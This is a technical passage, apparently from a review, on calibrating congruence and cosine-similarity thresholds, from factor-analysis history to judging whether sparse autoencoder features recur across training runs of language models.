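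For a long time, users of the congruence coefficient relied on rules of thumb, with cut-offs from 0.80 to 0.95. In 1977, Haven and ten Berge looked for an empirical basis for a cut-off and arrived at 0.85. Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge repeated and broadened their approach in 2006. They asked people who used factor analysis in their work to judge the similarity of pairs of factors, then compared these judgments with the coefficients. They concluded that values from 0.85 to 0.94 correspond to fair similarity and that factors with a value above 0.95 can be considered equal. These thresholds made the coefficient much easier to use. According to Lovik and colleagues, citations of the 2006 article on Google Scholar rose from 377 in March 2017 to 655 in May 2019.

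Lovik and colleagues also compared subsamples of a single survey from Flanders, so the same five factors should have appeared each time. Among the pairs that both the ordinary and the modified coefficient matched correctly, the ordinary coefficient ranged from 0.47 to 0.9997, and many correct pairs would have failed a cut-off of 0.80 or 0.95. The coefficient still separated matching from non-matching factors well on the whole, but Lovik and colleagues concluded that no single cut-off would have worked in every case.

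### What the thresholds calibrate

The 2006 study calibrated the coefficient against human interpretation. Its thresholds indicate how high congruence must be before a practitioner comparing two short lists of loadings would interpret both factors the same way. The practitioner can do this because each loading belongs to an item written in words. If two factors disagree mainly on "is talkative", the practitioner can see that and understand what the difference means.

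Unlike questionnaire items, the coordinates of a decoder vector have no wording to interpret. The probability of reaching a given congruence coefficient by chance also depends heavily on the number of coordinates. Between two random lists of ten loadings, the coefficient has a standard deviation of about 1/√10, or 0.32, so a value of 0.85 is less than three standard deviations above zero. In 4,096 dimensions, the same value is 54 standard deviations above zero. A threshold can therefore be too lenient for a short questionnaire but far stricter than needed to rule out chance in a language model, and meeting it still doesn't show whether two features mean the same thing.

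Two vectors can meet a threshold and still differ substantially. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.95, the component of one perpendicular to the other has length √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31. At a cosine of 0.85, that length is 0.53. At 0.7, the usual threshold for SAE features, it is 0.71, slightly longer than the parallel component. On a questionnaire, the perpendicular component is spread over items that a researcher can inspect, but in activation space it could be noise or a second concept that only one of the features represents.

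Averages cause trouble even on questionnaires. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, describe a study by Kojima and colleagues that factored 145 psychiatric symptom items twice, once from people's answers and once from a language model's embeddings of the wording. Both analyses produced a general factor on which all the items loaded, and the congruence between the two was 0.97. By the 2006 thresholds the factors are equal. But suppose, for illustration, that the loadings on each general factor average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the two sets of loadings were otherwise unrelated, their congruence would already be

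0.5² / (0.5² + 0.15²) = 0.92

and a Pearson correlation of 0.64 between them would be enough to raise it to 0.97. This is the weakness that Pinneau and Newhouse described. The narrower factors in the same study, which can't benefit from it as much, diverged.

For SAE features, a comparable calibration would need its own judges. They could rate pairs of features drawn at random from each range of cosines, seeing the texts on which each feature is active but not the cosine. The result would apply to that kind of SAE and that way of choosing pairs, and would need rechecking for others.

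### The search for a chance distribution

Other psychologists studied how high congruence can get by chance. Nesselroade and Baltes generated random data in 1970 and matched the resulting factors, and published further simulations with Labouvie the following year. Korth and Tucker (1975), in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, tabulated the coefficients that Tucker's matching method gives for chance factors. They suspected that a formula might reproduce their tables but didn't find one. In a 1979 erratum, they corrected the definition of the matrices that transform the factors and added that they had not used any transformations to calculate the coefficients. Ten Berge later proved, in *On the Equivalence of Two Oblique Congruence Rotation Methods, and Orthogonal Approximations*, that Tucker's method is equivalent to one by Meredith, which makes the two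 teams' results highly comparable.

Tucker's method can produce high agreement by chance because it transforms both sets of factors. It takes two tables of loadings, with one row per item and one column per factor, and looks for combinations of each table's columns that are as congruent as possible with each other. With 19 items and ten factors in each study, it will always find a perfect match. The columns of each table span a ten-dimensional subspace of a 19-dimensional space, and two such subspaces must share at least one direction because 10 + 10 is more than 19. With fewer factors, a perfect match is no longer guaranteed, but the best match can still be very good. At four items per factor, random-matrix theory shows that the best congruence between two random tables approaches about 0.87 as the tables grow, which is above the 0.85 threshold.

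Searching for the highest matches also raises congruence, even without a fitted rotation. In 1978 Korth published a significance test for factors that Raymond Cattell had matched by scanning, and Cattell published a reply the same year. Scanning a table of coefficients for high values is much like searching for nearest neighbours between two feature dictionaries. If two studies each have ten random factors on the same 30 items, the coefficient for a single pair has a standard deviation of 0.18, but the largest of the 100 coefficients is typically around 0.46 in absolute value.

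In *An Investigation of the Sampling Distribution of the Congruence Coefficient*, Broadbooks and Elmore (1983) constructed pairs of factors with true congruence from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and also 0.99. From these they simulated the answers of 50, 100 or 200 people to 10, 30 or 50 items and extracted one factor from each set of answers, repeating this 200 times for each combination. When the true congruence was zero, the coefficient behaved much like an ordinary correlation, with a variance equal to or smaller than expected, so the standard test for a correlation is safe to use there and, if anything, too cautious. The coefficient was biased slightly upwards for true values from 0.1 to 0.4, and slightly downwards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99.

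Broadbooks and Elmore's reassuring result about zero has a narrow scope because they extracted only one factor from each data set, so they had nothing to search through and no rotation to fit. They also fixed the true loadings in advance, so the coefficient varied only because the samples of people were limited. Sampling enough people would remove that variation, but not the chance similarity between two randomly chosen directions, which depends on the number of items.

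Skakun, Maguire and Hakstian (1976), in *An Application of Inferential Statistics to the Factorial Invariance Problem*, simulated the squared error left after an orthogonal Procrustes rotation for loading tables of various sizes, so that researchers could compare their own error with it. Paunonen studied chance congruence after Procrustes rotation in 1997, and Chan and colleagues proposed a bootstrap procedure for evaluating it in 1999. In general, a bootstrap repeats the analysis on new samples drawn with replacement from the original respondents. The spread of the results shows how much a coefficient depends on who happened to be in the sample. To find out how high a coefficient two unrelated factors would produce, the researcher still needs random or permuted data.

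### Why significance is too weak a test

Even with a correct chance distribution, rejecting the hypothesis that someone has matched random vectors does not establish that two factors are identical. Broadbooks and Elmore report that Korth acknowledged this about his own tables. Davenport made a similar objection in 1990, which Lovik and colleagues summarise as saying that significance tests often accept congruence values below 0.80 even when the factors are known to differ.

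Yanitski and Westbury extracted five factors from the embeddings of the items in a 50-item personality questionnaire and compared them with the factors in the answers of 874,434 people. The best match for Openness had a congruence of 0.92, but the best match for Agreeableness had only 0.52. If the loadings were random numbers centred on zero, the congruence would have a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14, and 0.52 would be nearly four standard deviations above zero, so there is some relationship. But two of the factors from the embeddings mixed most of the Extraversion items with five Agreeableness items, and a psychologist would not call the result Agreeableness.

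As the number of dimensions grows, the threshold for calling two vectors related falls further below the threshold for calling them the same. In a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, a congruence of about 0.23 is significant with 50 items, while a cosine of 0.026 is enough with 4,096 coordinates.

### Rotating noise onto noise

How much similarity a rotation can create follows from the Procrustes solution. Take n pairs of vectors in d dimensions, and draw every coordinate independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The vectors in a pair then have nothing to do with each other. The best rotation or reflection makes the sum of their dot products equal to s₁ + s₂ + …, the singular values of the matrix C = Σ h_B h_Aᵀ. The squared lengths on each side add up to about nd, so the average cosine after fitting is about

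(s₁ + s₂ + …) / (nd)

Suppose first that there are many more pairs than dimensions. Each entry of C is a sum of n products with mean 0 and variance 1, so it behaves like √n times a draw from a normal distribution. The singular values of a large d × d table of such draws add up to about (8/3π)·d^{3/2}, and 8/3π is 0.85. The average cosine is then

0.85 · √n · d^{3/2} / (nd) = 0.85 √(d/n)

When the number of pairs n is smaller than the number of dimensions d, and both are large, the same theory gives 1 − n/(4d), which is 0.75 at n = d.

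An example with two vectors from each model shows why a rotation can fit a small set so well. Suppose the two vectors in model A have a cosine of 0.2 with each other (78 degrees apart), and their counterparts in model B have a cosine of −0.1 (96 degrees apart). A rotation can put both pairs in the same plane and align their bisectors. Each vector is then about 9 degrees from its counterpart, which is a cosine of 0.99. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all random vectors are close to perpendicular to each other, so any small set of them has nearly the same shape as any other set of the same size, and a rotation can closely align the two.

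The table gives the average cosine for pure noise at a width of 4,096. For regression without a ridge penalty, this is the cosine between predicted and actual vectors.

| Pairs used for the fit | Fitted rotation | Fitted regression | Either map on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 8,192 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 12,800 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0 |
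| 40,960 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 409,600 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 |

At this width, pure noise would on average pass a threshold of 0.95 with up to about 800 pairs, and the 0.7 threshold with up to about 4,900. Regression fits noise even more closely because it has more freedom. When there are no more pairs than coordinates, it reproduces the target vectors exactly, whatever they are.

Borg and Mair (2022), in *A Note on Procrustean Fittings of Noisy Configurations*, found the same effect in two dimensions. Their example is a survey in which East and West German employees rated 13 aspects of work, such as income and job security. Multidimensional scaling turns each group's answers into a map with 13 points, and a Procrustes fit lays one map over the other. When Borg and Mair fitted random maps to each other, the average correlation between coordinates was 0.37 for 13-point maps and 0.19 for 50-point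 maps. (The formula 0.85√(d/n) gives slightly lower values, 0.33 and 0.17.) They recommend comparing any result with fits between many random maps.

They also found that the congruence of distances is almost useless with noisy data. Some researchers use it to avoid the rotation, listing the distances between all pairs of points in each map and computing the congruence of the two lists. On pure noise, it was about 0.81 with 100 points and 0.82 with 15,000. Distances are never negative, so their average alone produces congruence. Random points in a disc of radius 1 are 0.905 apart on average, and the mean of their squared distances is 1, so two unrelated sets of distances have a congruence of about 0.905²/1 = 0.82. The congruence is even higher in more dimensions, because random points in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart. For normally distributed noise in 4,096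 dimensions, it would be about 0.9999.

A fitted map's size can reveal a poor match. Borg and Mair let the fit stretch or shrink one map as well as rotate it, and they prove that the fitted map's size relative to the target equals the correlation between the two maps' coordinates. Users of the method had complained that their fitted maps came out too small, which happened because the match was poor. When points disagree in every direction, pulling them all towards the centre reduces the error. Cosine similarity discards this information about size.

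### Testing a map on held-out pairs

The last column of the table is zero because a rotation fitted to noise maps a new activation from model A to a direction unrelated to its counterpart in model B. The cosines then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Testing a map on pairs left out of the fit therefore distinguishes a real correspondence from one created by the fitting, even when the researcher has far too few pairs.

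It is useful to report both the fitted and the held-out cosine. Suppose that all vectors have length one, and that the best possible rotation, the one a researcher would find with unlimited data, gives an average cosine of ρ. On the pairs used for the fit, the fitted rotation does at least as well as the best possible one, because it was chosen for those pairs. On new pairs, it can't do better than ρ on average. So ρ should lie between the two cosines, apart from sampling error. A fitted cosine of 0.9 and a held-out cosine of 0.85 leave little doubt about ρ. If the held-out cosine is 0.2 instead, the models might share a great deal or very little, and more pairs are needed to find out which.

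The test pairs have to be kept out of every earlier choice, including which layers to compare and how strong a ridge penalty to use, and near-copies of a text shouldn't appear in both the fitting and test sets. Steering vectors also have to be computed from texts that weren't used to fit the map. A difference of means is a weighted sum of activations, so a linear map that carries each of those activations almost exactly to its counterpart will do the same for the sum. If a study fits the map to only a few hundred positive and negative texts and computes the steering vectors from the same texts, the transferred vector will match the target model's own vector even if the two models have nothing in common.

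A held-out cosine of zero is the right baseline only if both sets of activations have a mean of zero. If the mean activation contributes half of the squared length in each model, a rotation that aligns only the means will give a cosine of about 0.5 between any activation from A and any from B. Subtracting the means, computed on the fitting texts, removes most of this similarity. A more general safeguard is to shuffle the pairs, so that each text in A is matched with a random text in B, and repeat the entire procedure, including the test. Any remaining similarity comes from the overall shape of the two spaces.

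Some of the held-out texts should also express the concept being studied, because Sadeghi and Becker's maps did worse on such texts than on neutral ones.

### A permutation test from 2026

In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) used congruence to study how people phrase requests for advice to chatbots. They also measured what their procedure gives on data without structure. They had a language model describe 16,447 prompts by features such as the number of hedges and the specificity of the requirements. After processing, each prompt had 19 numbers, which factor analysis reduced to six factors. For four of the factors, congruence was at least 0.98 between two parts of the data and at least 0.97 between two collections of chats. The other two reached about 0.90 and 0.82. The paper places both values in the "fair" band, although that band starts at 0.85.

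They note that nobody had calibrated the conventional bands against any distribution, so they built one from shuffled data. They shuffled each of the 19 columns separately, which kept each feature's values but destroyed the relationships between features. They then split the data, extracted factors, applied a Procrustes rotation and computed congruence exactly as before. Twenty repetitions with six factors each gave 120 coefficients. Their mean was 0.38, their 95th percentile 0.67 and their maximum 0.97.

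With this procedure, a threshold of 0.7 would be only just above the 95th percentile of results from shuffled data. More surprisingly, the highest shuffled value was 0.974. When Baek and colleagues repeated the study with a stricter language model, all six factors had a congruence of at least 0.97 between the collections, but one of them, at 0.9701, was still below that maximum. They therefore decline to call any single value of 0.97 "excellent". Only one of the 120 shuffled values was higher than 0.9701, which gives a p-value of about 2/121, or 0.017, so the factor is unlikely to be a product of chance, and it is much less likely that all six are. But only six of the 120 values lie above the 95th percentile, and factors from the same repetition aren't independent, so a study that relies on the upper tail needs thousands of repetitions.

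Shuffling every column is also a lenient comparison, because it shows only what happens when the features are unrelated. Two collections of chats could each have a strong structure and still differ. Agreement can also come from the measurement. Baek and colleagues point out that a stable bias in the language model would recur as cleanly as a real pattern. They found an example of agreement caused by measurement in an earlier draft, where one feature had accidentally entered the analysis twice. The two identical columns produced their own hedging factor, and the groups of prompts built from the factors looked more reproducible with the error (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement) than after it was corrected (0.55).

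Baek and colleagues also checked how much of the agreement came from the Procrustes rotation. They compared the factors from the two halves of the data in the stricter version with and without it. The coefficients ranged from 0.9880 to 0.9979 without the rotation and from 0.9866 to 0.9987 with it, a gain they put at 0.001. The lowest value fell slightly because the rotation minimises the total error, which can make one factor match less well while improving the others. Since the factors already agreed without the rotation, it was not the source of their agreement.

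This check works because both halves use the same 19 features and the analysis had already rotated the factors to nearly the same position. Separately trained language models don't start out aligned in this way, so their raw cosines can be close to zero even if the models are identical up to a rotation. Fitting a rotation can also create far more artificial agreement between language models, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, compared with 15 in six dimensions.

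## Thresholds applied to sparse autoencoder features across training runs

When two SAEs are trained on the same layer of one model, chance or a fitted rotation can explain few of the cosine similarities above 0.7 between their features. Yet studies that use this threshold report that from under 2% to 94% of features recur in a second run. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers train the SAEs and what they count as a match.

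### Where the 0.7 threshold came from

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used a threshold of 0.7 to test whether a larger SAE finds information that a smaller one misses, or only describes the same information in more detail. They inserted features from the larger SAE into the smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature had added information; if it rose, the smaller SAE already covered that information and the combined SAE was counting it twice.

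"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" uses a cosine similarity threshold to predict whether inserting a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one will reduce reconstruction error, because there were too many combinations of features to test them all. The threshold came from an exploratory analysis of two SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, both trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Inserting a feature tended to reduce the error if its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and to increase it otherwise. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, the same analysis gave a threshold of 0.4.

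A simplified case suggests why the change might come near 0.7. Suppose that an activation is f·d, where d is the direction of the inserted feature. The smaller SAE has one relevant feature, whose direction d′ has a cosine of c with d. Its best reconstruction of the activation is c·f·d′, which leaves a squared error of (1 − c²)f². Inserting the new feature adds f·d, so the reconstruction is too large by c·f·d′ and the squared error becomes c²f². The insertion therefore reduces the error only if c² is less than 1 − c², or c is below 1/√2 (about 0.71).

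The crossover falls if several features of the smaller SAE each capture part of d. With three perpendicular features that each have a cosine of c with d, the insertion helps only if 3c² is below one half, which lowers the crossover to 0.41. This might explain the lower threshold for Gemma, but that is a guess. The threshold separates features that add information to another dictionary from features that don't, and a feature can add nothing even when no single feature in the other dictionary corresponds to it.

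In the GPT-2 comparison, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. One of these features was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of around 0.3 with it. On tokens where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. But when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some feature in the other SAE.

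This agreed with earlier work by Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024). In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, they found their training runs robust to a change of seed, although they tried only two seeds.

### Two groups of cosines

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so the two runs differed only in their starting weights. Only 42% of the features matched under their strict rule, which applies a 0.7 threshold to both encoder and decoder vectors.

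The cosines between paired features fell into a high group, which Paulo and Belrose treat as shared features, and a low group, which they treat as orphans. They also plotted how the share of matched features changes with the threshold before choosing 0.7. Pairs for which the encoder and decoder vectors gave the same match had an average cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the rest. Even 0.33 is about twice the highest cosine expected from 32,768 random directions at this width.

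The average of 0.72 is just above the 0.7 threshold, so if many of these pairs have cosines near 1, many others must fall well below it. The rule would discard those pairs even though the encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner out of 32,768. That agreement is some evidence of a real correspondence, but the two matches aren't independent, because a feature's encoder and decoder vectors often resemble each other.

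A threshold between two groups of cosines makes sense only if the groups barely overlap. The following figures are for two made-up groups of normally distributed cosines, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in the high group and 0.15 in the low group.

| Mean of each group | Share of pairs in the high group | Share above 0.7 | Share of pairs above 0.7 that come from the low group |
|---|---|---|---|
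| 0.85 and 0.35 | 50% | 47% | 1% |
| 0.75 and 0.50 | 50% | 39% | 12% |
| 0.75 and 0.50 | 10% | 15% | 54% |

In the first case, moving the threshold a little would hardly matter. In the last case, most pairs above the threshold belong to the low group because that group is so large. The best threshold therefore depends on how many features recur, which is what the researcher is trying to measure.

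Finding two groups of feature pairs does not show that the paired features in the higher group mean the same thing. Song and colleagues tested this on paired features from two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. They had one language model describe each feature and another rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10.

| Absolute decoder cosine | Number of pairs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
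| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The ratings support using the cosine as a rough guide to meaning, but they don't single out 0.7. They climb steadily through the lower ranges, and the top range, which contains 83% of the pairs, extends from well below 0.7 to 1. Each average also rests on only 20 pairs. Rating pairs in narrower ranges between 0.5 and 1 would show whether there is a natural place to put a threshold. (A stricter check is Li's, which compares what happens to the output when each feature of a pair is removed.)

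### More seeds and larger dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in any other run, only about 1% of features (0.58⁸) would have no match in any of the other eight runs. In fact, about 35% had no match, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The number of features unique to one run fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that continues towards zero.

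Features that recurred in more runs tended to have better explanations, as measured by how well a language model could use the explanation to predict where the feature is active. But many features found in only one run also had good explanations, so a single SAE probably misses some features that a researcher would find meaningful. Recurrence was less clearly related to how often a feature was active. The most frequently active features recurred in all eight other runs and the rarest in none, but many features found in only one run were active more often than the average feature that recurred in every run.

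The share of matched features fell as dictionaries grew, in line with the 30% for the large dictionary on Llama 3 8B. It also fell when more features could be active on each token and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger.

The activation function also mattered. Most of these SAEs were TopK SAEs. On GPT-2, SAEs that instead set negative coefficients to zero and penalise the sum of the coefficients (an L1 penalty) shared more features across seeds. This helps explain the 94% that Leask and colleagues found, since their SAEs were of this kind and mostly smaller.

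### Reappearance across 96 runs

A comparison of two runs shows whether a feature recurred once, but not how likely it is to recur. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues estimated that probability by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active on each token, and all of them saw the same billion tokens in the same order. Taking one SAE as the reference, they calculated for each of its features

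p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

The average p̂ was about 0.75. By the paper's definitions, 52% of the features were stable (p̂ of at least 0.95), recurring in nearly every run, and 10% were unstable (p̂ of at most 0.05), recurring in almost none. The remaining 38% fit neither category.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing unstable ones. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44%). Unstable features often responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, against 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4%, against 32%.

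In an appendix, they varied the threshold for several kinds of SAE. Raising it left fewer stable features and more unstable ones in every case, but the order of the SAE types stayed the same. The threshold therefore seems safer for ranking methods than for stating how many features recur. They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of thresholds, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable, so SAE training alone does not produce the stability seen in the trained model. Some features of the untrained model still received high explanation scores, which shows that a convincing description is poor evidence that a feature will recur.

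More training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The effect of dictionary size was less consistent than Paulo and Belrose found. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% on layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### Why 42% and 0.75 are not comparable

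An average reappearance probability of 0.75 means that about 75% of a dictionary's features match when it is compared with one other SAE. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is also a share of matching features, but the two studies differ in nearly everything else, so the figures are hard to compare directly.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of the sixth feed-forward block | Residual stream, layer 7 |
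| Features | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Vectors that must match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Partners | One-to-one | Several features may share one |

The encoder condition alone could account for the gap. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook applied both rules to the same SAEs, which they had trained on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48% of the features had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some feature in another run. The share fell to 1.7% when they also required the encoder vectors to match, with the same feature as the decoder match.

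The choice of pairing rule made little difference in either study. Isolating the other causes would require applying both rules to both sets of SAEs.

### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

A feature can fail to recur because the second SAE didn't learn the information that the feature represents, or because it divided the same information differently. Suppose part of the activation varies within a plane. One SAE learns three directions in that plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly, using at most two directions with positive coefficients. But every direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other set, so the highest cosine is 0.5 and no feature matches at any threshold above that.

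Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that the unstable features in GPT-2 lie in a subspace that is largely reproducible across runs, even though the individual features are not. They collected the decoder vectors of the unstable features in one run and found the few directions that captured most of the vectors' squared length. These directions captured the unstable features of other runs nearly as well.

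The larger the subspace, the less this explains. The unstable features occupied about 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features, by a measure based on how evenly the vectors spread over their principal directions. Even a random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture 59% of a vector's squared length on average, so the match between runs is more informative for the few most important directions than for the whole subspace.

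An artificial example supports the explanation more directly. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 could point anywhere and 20 lay in a single plane. They trained TopK SAEs on sums of eight randomly chosen features. The 80 unrestricted features recurred almost perfectly across seeds, while the 20 in the plane recurred about a quarter of the time. So features confined to a small subspace can be unstable even when the SAEs recover that subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a language model has the same origin.

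They also built new SAEs by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates with the same 0.7 threshold, and keeping the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. But some of their features became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that directions specific to one run can still improve reconstruction.

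### Average similarity instead of a threshold

Song and colleagues avoid a threshold by reporting PW-MCC, the average absolute cosine similarity over the best one-to-one pairing of features. PW-MCC was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They present this as evidence that consistent features are attainable, despite the pessimism that followed Paulo and Belrose's result.

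The contrast is partly due to different units. Given the number of pairs in each range of the ratings table, an average of 0.80 implies that between about 48% and 83% of the pairs have an absolute cosine above 0.7. Adding a condition on the encoder could lower that share to 42% or less. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings for each type of SAE to get the highest PW-MCC over three runs, so 0.80 is closer to the best available result than to a typical one.

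Features active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51, while those active on more than 26,700 per million had 0.96. An auditor searching for a rare but dangerous behaviour would therefore learn little from the average across all features.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency, adapting a theorem about two dictionaries that both reconstruct a set of activations exactly, using k features at a time. If different combinations of k coefficients always give different activations, and the data are varied enough, the two dictionaries must be the same apart from the order and scale of their vectors. If N is the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary, k·N² suitable examples are enough to guarantee this. For 16 features with three active at a time, N is 560, so this is 940,800 examples. For 16,384 features with 64 active,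 it is more than 10³⁰⁰.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. In Song and colleagues' test with 16 true features in eight dimensions, a TopK SAE needed only 50,000 examples to recover the features with an average absolute cosine of 0.97. SAEs trained on language models leave some reconstruction error, so they don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle, but it can't be used to predict how consistent these SAEs will be in practice.

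An SAE with an L1 penalty scored only 0.63 in the same test. That is about what random vectors would score, because in eight dimensions the nearest of 16 random directions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68, and one-to-one pairing lowers this somewhat.

TopK SAEs were also more consistent than standard L1 SAEs in Song and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, which contradicts Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose. In these experiments, 81% of the features in an L1 SAE were stable, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with about as many active features per token. But the L1 SAE reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

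The number of dead features, which are hardly ever active, might explain part of the contradiction, as Paulo and Belrose suggested in the discussion of their paper. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered the average cosine. If 20% of a dictionary's features are dead and have an average cosine of 0.15, and the rest average 0.90, the overall average is 0.75. Leaving out the dead features raises it to 0.90 without any change in the SAE.

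### Should SAE features be unique?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should make consistency an explicit goal when developing SAEs. If each run gives different features, other teams can't replicate a finding about a feature or reuse its label. When an SAE is trained on private data, recurrence across runs is also one of the few ways to tell a feature of the data from an accident of training. They concede that perfect agreement is unlikely on real data, and ask researchers to report consistency along with reconstruction error and sparsity.

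Paulo and Belrose see an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features a model really uses. The SAE's training objective has many local optima, and runs with different seeds can end up in different ones. On this view, low agreement between runs doesn't necessarily mean that either run is faulty.

One of Song and colleagues' own simulations lends this some support. They trained SAEs with 160 features on data generated from 80 true ones. The best 80 features in an SAE had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the average between two SAEs was only 0.77. Each SAE had recovered the true features almost completely, but the 80 spare features could differ between runs, which lowered the agreement.

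SAEs could agree perfectly across seeds without having found a unique set of features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. These parts resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. Whether a dictionary contains "Einstein" or only its components therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size, and agreement between seeds at one size cannot show which description is correct.

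*PhysSAE* goes furthest in treating different dictionaries as equally valid. For each of its physics networks, it compares three SAEs trained from different seeds, and it interprets their average paired cosine of about 0.35 as a sign that they found different but equally valid decompositions. In support, it reports that measurements of where the causally important activity lies are stable, but they are stable across seeds of the physics network, not of the SAE. The 0.35 also needs a baseline. In a network with 64 coordinates, the best match to a feature among 256 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.34, so SAEs of that size with this average might have nothing in common.

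How much it matters that features recur across SAEs depends on how they are used. A researcher who steers one model with one feature can test the feature's effect directly and doesn't need it to appear in another SAE. Someone who wants to reuse labels, or who claims to have listed the concepts a model represents, needs features that recur.

### When the training set-up produces the agreement

Researchers who make consistency a goal have an incentive to raise the score, and some ways of raising it give little evidence of whether the features are real. Jedryszek and Crook penalized the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights. In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, the share of features matching under the strict rule rose from below 2% to about 35%, and the share with a decoder cosine above 0.7 rose from below 10% to about 50%.

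These percentages refer only to surviving features. The penalised SAE with 40 active features per token had 1,699 of them, and the ordinary one had 16,384. Under the strict rule, the number of matches therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, much less than a tenfold increase. By decoder cosine alone, the number may even have fallen, from about 1,640 (10% of 16,384) to about 850 (50% of 1,699). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary. They left the obvious test, training an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features, to future work.

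A shared seed can produce agreement even more directly. All of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs share one, and Paulo and Belrose warn that this probably affected a 2024 study by Balagansky and colleagues, which reported that features match well between SAEs on neighbouring layers. Leask and colleagues derived their threshold of 0.4 from two SAEs in the same collection, but these differ in size, so their starting weights may not have matched.

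Two features could pass a cosine threshold of 0.7 because their decoder vectors started out identical, even if they learned nothing in common. If training turns each vector by an angle θ, in unrelated directions, the parts they learned are nearly perpendicular to each other in a high-dimensional space, so the cosine between the final vectors is about cos²θ. This stays above 0.7 until each vector has turned by more than 33 degrees.

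Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found this problem in a method designed to make SAEs more stable. In an archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, every decoder vector is a weighted average of a fixed set of points among the activations, plus at most a small correction. Those points are cluster centres found by the k-means algorithm. The centres were the same in every run, so all runs began with identical dictionaries.

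To separate the effect of the method from that of its starting vectors, Brzozowski and Chung initialized ordinary TopK SAEs with the same cluster centres. They measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) over the best one-to-one pairing. The table gives their results as cosines.

| SAE | Image model (DINOv2) | Language model (Pythia-160M) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 0.80 |
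| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.93 | 0.89 |

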